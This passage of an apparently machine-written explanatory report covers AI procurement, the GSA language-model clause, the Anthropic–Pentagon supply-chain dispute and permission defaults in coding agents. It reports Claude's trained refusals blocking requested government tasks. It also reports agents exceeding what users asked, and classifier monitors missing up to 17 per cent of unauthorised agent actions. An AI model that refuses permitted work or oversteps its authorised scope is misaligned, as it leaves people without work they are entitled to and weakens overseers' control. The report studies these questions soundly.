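A right left out of a contract is harder to add later. Under the federal purchasing rules in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), an official may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return. In the EU, a large enough change to a public contract can require the buyer to hold a new competition.

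A buyer regains some bargaining power at renewal if it can still manage without the product. Federal agencies faced such a renewal in autumn 2026. Anthropic had been selling them its Claude models for a dollar per user, and Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the offer would run until 31 October. Four days before that date, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the new terms were a 40 per cent discount on metered use, with no minimum purchase. An agency whose staff had built Claude into their daily work had little time to compare alternatives.

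Some buyers run the stages together on purpose. The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, created in 2020 and its preferred route for software since March 2025, replaces much of the paperwork designed for ships and aircraft with a short statement of needs. Programmes must deliver something usable within about a year of first spending money, and then keep releasing improvements. They also need a user agreement, which commits the people who will operate the software to take part in its development. This could help oversight a good deal, because operators see early versions and can object to them. But the system they oversee keeps changing. A tool might at first sort drone images by location. A later release might rank them by urgency, and another might hide those with low scores. No single release looks like the purchase of a system that decides what an analyst sees, so there may be no obvious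 moment to ask how the analyst would notice a wrongly hidden image. The user agreement could create one, for instance by letting operators hold back a release until they have tested it.

### Routes that avoid AI review

Organisations acquire many AI systems without full competitive bidding. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities. They found that practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms determine which AI a city buys and who holds power over it afterwards. Cities have begun to add questions about AI to their formal solicitations, but four common ways of acquiring AI bypass those solicitations.

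Cooperative purchasing lets a city buy under a contract that another public body has already put out to bid. The first buyer may have checked the price and the supplier's finances carefully but never asked about error rates, and it may have used the product quite differently.

A free trial involves no payment, so it may never reach the purchasing department. By the time the vendor asks the city to pay, staff have reorganised their work around the tool, and following a review that recommends against it would mean taking away something they use.

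Organisations don't require competing offers for purchases below a set value, and an employee can often make these purchases with a payment card. The price of an AI service is a poor indication of its consequences. At a dollar per user, an agency could give Claude to 3,000 employees for $3,000, well under the $15,000 limit for the simplest federal purchases. Federal rules on AI still apply to such a purchase, but no large budget request draws attention to it.

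AI is hardest to notice when it arrives as a feature that a supplier adds to software already under contract. Suppose the benefits office has used the same case-management program for eight years, and an update adds a button that summarises each claim. A caseworker who uses the button is relying on an AI system that her employer never chose, bought or tested, and the summary might leave out the sentence in which the cleaner explains her double shifts.

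The study's 19 interviews can show that these routes exist and how they work, but not how much AI passes through each. The employees interviewed also came from cities that had someone overseeing AI purchases, and many smaller places probably have no one in that role.

### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other US federal agencies use to buy goods and services. On 19 October 2026, its clause 552.239-7001, on safeguarding government data in large language models, became mandatory for new GSA contracts that involve buying such systems. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which binds its contracting officers before a formal rulemaking takes place. These officers, who have the authority to sign and change contracts, may decide whether to add the clause to existing ones.

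According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of it. It expressly covers document and productivity programs with such features, so it applies to some of the AI built into ordinary office software. It does not cover a supplier's purely internal use of AI. It also would not cover the benefits tool if that tool calculates a risk score by conventional statistical methods, or the many other systems that rank, score and flag people without a language model.

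Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree". An employee therefore cannot waive what the contracting officer negotiated by accepting those terms. The override matters for testing because some software licences forbid customers to benchmark the product.

The government may run its own automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities it chooses. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the tests can cover the system as the supplier has deployed and configured it for government users, and that the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the tools for testing it in that form. This makes the right more useful, because a company's general-purpose model may behave quite differently once a supplier has added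 instructions, filters and a search tool.

The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the performance problem satisfactorily (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final wording requires no finding of fault, so an agency can suspend use before investigating. But the right belongs to "the Government", so an employee who sees something alarming still needs authority from her own agency to stop the model, or quick access to someone who has it.

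The supplier must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It must also report, within seven calendar days, a material change that makes outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens the model's safeguards. The notice of a change must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what harm the supplier found.

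The seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, as Zava points out, so the notice is not advance warning. Suppose a supplier updates a model, discovers three weeks later that the update has made it worse, and reports this a week later. An office that receives 120 recommendations each working day will have acted on about 2,400 by then. A supplier that never looks for a decline may never have anything to report, which makes the government's own tests more important.

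Before a supplier withdraws a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the withdrawal, the supplier only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange early access to the successor. Such withdrawals are routine. For example, on 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model.

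Under the flow-down requirement, the main contractor must impose the clause's terms on subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model and handle government data. It must also use its best efforts to vet them, and it remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

The last important term limits the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs to 25 per cent of an order's value if the government ends the order because the supplier is at fault. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000. If removing the system and moving the work elsewhere costs $180,000, the agency has to pay the other $80,000. A manager deciding whether to end a disappointing contract will probably take that expense into account.

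### What changed between March and October, and why suppliers objected

In March 2026, GSA published a much broader draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would have gone into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", which Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* ranked among its most consequential provisions. The draft also barred systems from refusing requests because of their suppliers' "discretionary policies". The best-known policies of this kind limit military use. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* noted that the draft did not define the term, and that developers build many safety mechanisms into a model during training, so they cannot easily separate these from other restrictions and switch them off for one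 customer.

The June draft covered only language models, and it narrowed the licence to the scope of the contract, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explained. It also added protections for suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed an exception for trade secrets and a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government terminated a contract for fault. GSA then received more than 75 comments and changed the text again:

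| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside common commercial products | Exempt | Covered if the language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier satisfactorily addresses performance issues | At any time |
| Supplier's share of decommissioning costs | Capped at a percentage for the contracting officer to fill in | Capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |
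| Flow-down | Depends on a company's role, such as developer or operator | Applies only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding partisan judgments | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |

Suppliers objected mainly to being held responsible for models they did not control. Many companies that sell AI to the government did not make the model inside their product. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-employee firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for the model company's compliance with every provision, although its only agreement with that company was a click-through contract it could not negotiate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued that contractors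 "can only be responsible for matters within their control" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal.

Nvidia objected to the flow-down rule because of its effect on open models, which anyone can download and run. The publisher of an open model may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. It could not comply with terms it had never agreed to, so the rule would in effect have barred its models from federal contracts. Nvidia proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this idea.

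The suppliers' objection is reasonable because, like the caseworker, they would answer for things they could not change. But a contractor has more options than she does, since it chooses which model to build on, can test it before bidding and can charge for the risk. It is also the only company in the chain with a contract with the agency, so if it bore no responsibility for the model, the agency might have no one to hold to account for a failure. The final clause keeps the contractor responsible but asks in several places for "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts", so a dispute may depend on how hard the contractor tried.

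Civil-society groups worried about how the government would use its new powers. The final clause still lets it test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and that it could mean different things to different people. An agency that may test for something undefined and suspend use whenever it likes has considerable influence over what a supplier's model will say. Because the right to suspend requires no proof, it is valuable for safety but also easy to misuse.

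### M-25-22 and the EU model clauses

The clause is one way to put a wider federal policy into contracts. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 on how agencies should buy AI. Its companion, M-25-21, covers how they use it. M-25-22 tells agencies to involve specialists from several departments in planning a purchase, to test the products on offer where practicable, and to write performance monitoring into the contract. Agencies must guard against lock-in, for example by ensuring they can move their data and models to another supplier. Suppliers may not train publicly or commercially available models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The memorandum also warns agencies that suppliers may use AI in services where it isn't expected, and suggests asking bidders to disclose it.

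M-25-22 instructs agencies, so a supplier has no obligations to an agency under it until the agency puts a corresponding term in the contract. GSA's clause covers only language models, so an agency that buys a risk-scoring tool must draft its own testing and monitoring terms.

European public buyers can start from model contractual clauses that a community of practice supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for other AI. Both are voluntary, and buyers attach them to an ordinary contract that covers matters such as price and liability. The full version turns much of the AI Act into promises the supplier makes directly to the buyer, on risk management, data, documentation, logs, accuracy and human oversight. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions.

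For the benefits office, the European clauses fit better than the American one. They cover the tool whether or not it contains a language model, and a city could use them now, well before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The duty to help explain decisions would have been useful when the cleaner complained. An annex sets out the agreed oversight measures, and the city could state there that each review takes twenty minutes and that the supplier will report error rates for irregular earnings. But somebody has to fill in the annex, and a vague entry would help no more than vague instructions for use.

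GSA's clause is more concrete on suspension and replacement. A European buyer that wants the right to stop at any time, or 30 days with the old and new models side by side, would be wise to add those terms itself.

### What a right to test requires

Suppose the city had obtained a right to test, advance access to new versions and the power to suspend, and the supplier then announced a minor update with a fifteen-day evaluation window. To use that window, the office would need claims with known correct answers, access to the version its caseworkers will use, and someone with the time and skill to run the comparison. Zava writes that a buyer without its own test cases can only wait for the window to close.

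The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Suppose irregular earnings appear in 5 per cent of claims, and the current version gets 10 per cent of those claims wrong while the update will get 20 per cent wrong. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about ten with irregular earnings. The office would expect one error in those ten from the old version and two from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it tested 200 claims that all involved irregular earnings, it would expect about 20 errors from the old version and 40 from the new, which is hard to attribute to chance. To assemble that set, the office must already know that irregular earnings cause errors, and the project manager left that information out of the caseworkers' guide.

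Preparing the correct answers also takes time. At twenty minutes a claim, an experienced caseworker would need about 67 hours to decide 200 claims, or nine and a half seven-hour days. A fifteen-day window contains ten or eleven working days, so an office that starts when the notice arrives will have its answers just as the window closes. If it prepared them a year earlier, it can run the comparison in an afternoon and use the remaining time to raise objections with the supplier.

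Access can fail in less obvious ways. The supplier might offer a demonstration copy without the city's settings, from which the city would learn little about the scores caseworkers will see. The testing tools may also belong to a supplier, which can withdraw them. OpenAI scheduled its service for evaluating models to close on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic had set for retiring its older Sonnet model. A customer using the service to choose a replacement for that model would have lost the service and the model on the same day.

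An audit right likewise requires funding, a standard for judging the system, and permission for the auditor to see more than the supplier's own summary. Neither an audit nor an automated test of the model shows whether caseworkers catch its mistakes. To find that out, the office would have to show them known errors under ordinary working conditions. It can do this without the supplier's permission if it can insert test claims into the queue.

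The office should also decide what counts as failure before the results come in. If it has agreed to refuse any update that doubles the error rate for any group of claims, it will know what to do when a test finds one. Otherwise the steering group will probably discuss the finding at its next monthly meeting, after the update has gone live.

### Why a city cannot bargain like GSA

Federal contracts are valuable enough that large companies spent months arguing over the wording of one clause. Even so, GSA made concessions on scope, flow-down and liability, and some companies warned that they might sell to the government through other channels. A city with one small subscription has far less bargaining power. The supplier may refuse to change its standard terms because a lawyer's time could cost more than the profit on the sale, and because a special testing arrangement for one customer is inconvenient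 to maintain.

Federal agencies can also generally end a contract for their own convenience and pay only for what they have received, plus reasonable costs. The benefits office, by contrast, owes its full annual fee. A clause that stops the fee during a suspension may help a small buyer more than an elaborate audit right, because it removes a reason to keep running a system the buyer doubts.

Buyers can pool their bargaining power. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José helped to found in 2023, publishes template agreements and a standard fact sheet on which suppliers describe their systems. A supplier has more reason to complete the form properly for hundreds of agencies than for a single city. Cooperative purchasing often bypasses AI review, but it could work in the same way. If the lead buyer obtains test access and error rates by type of claim, every city that joins the contract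 gets them too, including cities that could never afford their own review.

Even then, each city would need its own test cases. The lead buyer's claimants may rarely have irregular earnings, and its caseworkers may have twenty minutes for each refusal instead of seven.

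## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over who may restrict use

Contracts can also limit what the buyer does. AI companies commonly include a usage policy in their terms of sale, which lists things customers agree not to do with their models. A city with one small subscription usually has to accept it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept the policy of one supplier, Anthropic. The dispute has so far led to two federal court rulings with opposite results.

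### The contract, the directive and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target without a person deciding.

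The two limits caused no recorded trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

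On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made this negotiating demand a rule for every supplier by directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

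Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Two formal letters dated 3 March followed. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that each letter invoked a different statute and that Anthropic challenged them in different courts. On 4 March, the day the letters arrived, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating for the department, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

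### The case for each side

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide within the Constitution what the armed forces may do. If Anthropic can rule out a use that the law permits, its executives are in effect making military policy, though the public did not elect them and cannot remove them.

There is also a practical argument against supplier limits. Somebody has to interpret a phrase such as "mass surveillance", and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's opinion. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. The limits might also affect how the model behaves. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a judge's concern about "overly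 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A department that buys from several companies would have to track each company's limits, and its staff might be allowed to do a task with one model but not another.

Anthropic based its position on knowledge of its own product and did not claim authority over military decisions. Amodei said publicly that those decisions belong to the department and that the company had never objected to particular operations. But after training and testing Claude, Anthropic did not believe it could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill people. A promise to stay within the law would not resolve this concern, because a lawful use can still be beyond what a system does well.

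Anthropic argued separately that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people. Legislators had little reason to forbid the agency from compiling a profile of each person, because it could never have hired enough analysts to do so, but a model could do the work. Anthropic also maintained that a supplier may decline to sell for purposes it objects to, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company.

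Anthropic's reliability argument is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's position than its surveillance argument. It would justify a limit only until tests showed that a model was good enough, and the two sides could in principle agree on the tests. The department already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Anthropic knows more about how the model fails, and the department knows more about the conditions in which it will use the model. The surveillance argument would apply even if Claude never made a mistake. The Pentagon's objection is stronger here, because Anthropic would be filling what it sees as a gap in the law, which is ordinarily the job of Congress. However, Anthropic's refusal to take part would not prevent the government from using another supplier.

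Neither side disputed that the department could buy its AI elsewhere. The litigation was about what else the department could do to a supplier that refused its terms.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", but Congress defined that risk differently in each:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
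| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

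The San Francisco case went to Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley v. Workday*. She held that § 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and the government eventually dropped that argument and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

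Lin also found that officials had skipped safeguards. Congress requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, yet nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

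She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. Her ruling extended to the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different view in April, when it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

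Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

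The majority held that this counts as manipulating a product's function even without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not help its case, because the department will need new versions and Anthropic trains each of them. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. It found no retaliation because he had acted in response to the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not its campaign for AI regulation.

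Hegseth demanded a change to the contract, but the risk that the majority described comes mainly from training. A company could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still train its model to refuse some lawful tasks. In San Francisco the government said it feared this, and Lin took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the terms. The evidence of refusals may also be weaker than it sounds, because the episode that Lin's order describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, which was using the commercial model instead of the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

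Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only acts that are subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law point to different threats.

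Henderson's reading seems better to the extent that every AI company trains its models to refuse something. If that alone counts as manipulation, the secretary could designate any of them. The majority would reply that the statute still requires him to find a national security risk and show that excluding the supplier is necessary. The protection these requirements give depends on how closely judges examine his findings, and this panel did not examine them very closely.

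### How both rulings can stand

The rulings can coexist because they concern different designations under different definitions. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under § 4713, so Lin could not have set aside the exclusion under that section. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower statute. The courts' views on motive are harder to reconcile, since both looked at the same events and only one saw retaliation.

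In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, so GSA was able to agree on new terms with Anthropic in October.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

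Until then, a supplier that wants to limit military use has to consider more than the loss of one contract. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they all took effect. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects to the uncertainty other contractors face. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its objection is unsurprising, but its members do have to decide what to put in their own usage policies.

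### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever hold a veto. Under his January directive, companies signing new AI contracts with the department are supposed to accept the "any lawful use" term.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a competitor that had just won business his company had lost, so his description is poor evidence of how well the layer works.

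OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position close to the department's on who decides. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes from a partial transcript, reviewed by CNBC, of a staff meeting in early March. Altman told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

A supplier can accept the Pentagon's wording and still rely on technical safeguards to prevent some uses. This compromise is less secure after the D.C. Circuit's ruling than it was in February. If restrictions trained into Claude can amount to manipulation, a rival's safety layer that blocks a lawful task might too, even if the rival negotiated its contract amicably.

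### A limit the supplier cannot observe

The dispute was about Anthropic's right to forbid two uses, but the company apparently could not have detected either of them. Anthropic's commercial service includes safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

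If an analyst had used Claude to search the private messages of a million Americans, Anthropic would not have found out unless somebody told it. In many cases Anthropic did not deal directly with the military user, because a contractor such as Palantir had built Claude into its own product.

Asking the contractor is one of the few ways left for a supplier to learn whether its customer is keeping to the contract, but the question may be used against the supplier. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that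 Anthropic would keep its software running.

The same lack of visibility matters after a disaster. On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time and helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Since Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, it had no direct way to find out what role, if any, Claude played in that strike.

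Even if Maven was running Claude, Claude may not have contributed to the strike. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

If a person approved the target, Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would probably not have applied, even if that person had relied too heavily on a machine's recommendation. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour. The time spent reviewing each one depends on the number of reviewers and how much they had prepared beforehand. A supplier outside the military network cannot find out either, and a rule requiring a human decision leaves both to the deployer.

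Giving Anthropic the prompts would be one remedy, but the Pentagon has good reasons not to send a private company a record of its operations. It could instead have its own inspectors examine the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, and tell Anthropic only whether anyone had breached the contract. Anthropic would then have to trust the inspectors, who would need to be independent enough to report a breach by their own department.

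The supplier of the benefits tool is in a very different position. It runs the tool on its own servers, so it may be able to see that caseworkers approve most refusals within seconds. It could require a minimum review in its terms and check whether the city complies. Unlike Anthropic, it could also change the screen on which caseworkers approve refusals.

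## How default settings decide which actions a person reviews

The screen where the caseworkers approve refusals is one of many default settings that determine which of an AI system's actions a person sees.

### Who can change a setting

A supplier ships its product with built-in values. The customer's administrator can replace some of them for the whole organisation, a team can do so for a shared project, and an individual can do so for her own work. When these choices conflict, the software needs an order of priority. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, has a published one. Anthropic ranks the levels like this, strongest first:

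| Level | Who controls it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | The administrator | Every developer's machine |
| Command line | The developer | One session |
| Local | The developer | Her own copy of one project |
| Project | The team | Everyone who works on the project |
| User | The developer | All her projects |

Under this order, a team may set Claude Code to ask before every command, but any developer on the team can choose a looser setting for her own copy of the project unless the administrator has locked it. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a stricter value from a lower level still counts for a few security settings, so a developer can be more cautious there than her employer requires. Claude Code instead combines rules about particular actions across levels, and a rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode.

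Anthropic's built-in values apply only where nobody has set anything, but they have a great deal of influence because many customers set very little. The supplier also decides which settings exist and who can change them. In the benefits office, the IT manager can change the risk score, but the caseworker cannot change anything.

A supplier can also change which settings take priority. *Claude Code v2.1.331* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site oaoage, reports that a November 2026 release of Claude Code gave Windows registry policies priority over the file where administrators can also keep managed settings. If an administrator had set different values in the two places, the update could change which one applied.

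### What each kind of default shows the overseer

An approval gate makes the system wait for permission. In Claude Code's Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read project files freely but must ask before most edits, commands and network connections. The developer therefore sees nearly every consequential step, but in a form chosen by the supplier, usually the command itself with a short description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the paper notes that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

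Gates also differ in the answers they allow. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to confirm an action or let them change its details before it runs. With the second type of gate, the caseworker could correct the cleaner's income instead of only accepting or rejecting the refusal. Claude Code's prompts often include an option to approve and not be asked again. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, this choice is permanent within that project for shell commands (text instructions to the computer), but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. A developer who chose it for a shell command may have forgotten months later that she no longer reviews that command.

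Permissions determine what an agent can do, whether or not it asks first. An agent often works through its user's account and can do everything the user can, including things the user has never done and may not know are possible. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the workspace they had been given. Such actions don't trigger an alert, because the agent hasn't broken any rule.

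Alert thresholds decide how suspicious an action must look before a person reviews it, and a threshold that reduces false alarms can also let more harmful actions through. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A fast filter looks at each one, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the filter alone flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of actions in which the agent had exceeded what its user authorised. Adding the slower check cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent, and the user gets no warning about the actions the classifier misses. The estimate of misses rests on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

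The order of a review queue matters when reviewers get tired or run out of time. Suppose the benefits tool lists its recommended refusals with the highest risk scores first. The claims just above the cut-off, where a small error in someone's income would change the recommendation, come last, so caseworkers reach them at the end of the day or not at all. Listing the claims closest to the cut-off first would fix this without changing the model.

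Logging defaults affect what someone can discover later. A log might record that the caseworker approved the refusal at 10:42 but not when she opened the claim or whether she looked at the payslips. An auditor could then count approvals but not tell careful ones from reflexive ones. If the system deletes its logs after 30 days and the cleaner appeals after 45, the tribunal will have only the caseworker's memory. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would prevent this, but it does not yet apply to the benefits tool.

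Suppliers can also switch on a feature for customers who never asked for it. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and later versions start in auto mode for other customers too. Users and administrators who had already set a different default kept it. Hightower (2026) warned that for everyone else, a written control under which "the developer approves each action" expired that day. An organisation with such a policy could still show it unchanged to an auditor in September, although its developers were no longer approving most actions.

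Automatic updates raise the same problem without any visible change to the screen. According to oaoage, since 30 November 2026 Claude Code has automatically updated add-ons from sources the administrator has configured, unless the administrator switches this off. Security fixes arrive promptly this way, but test results apply only to the version tested. In July 2026 a company working for Anthropic compared auto mode with a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI had released a new version by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, and Anthropic added a footnote saying that the new version could change the results. A contract may entitle the buyer to notice of such changes, but the update setting determines whether they are installed before anyone has read the notice.

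### How firmly people keep defaults

People tend to keep what someone has preselected for them. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues covered 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found that a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, translates this into people choosing a preselected option 27 per cent more often. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both apply to an IT manager who leaves the supplier's risk score unchanged because they assume the supplier knows best.

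Results varied a lot around the average. Several of the 58 studies found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default put people off it. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. It also cites an experiment in which 82 per cent of participants agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was the default, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. Nearly all of the difference between the two defaults therefore came from the one against donation.

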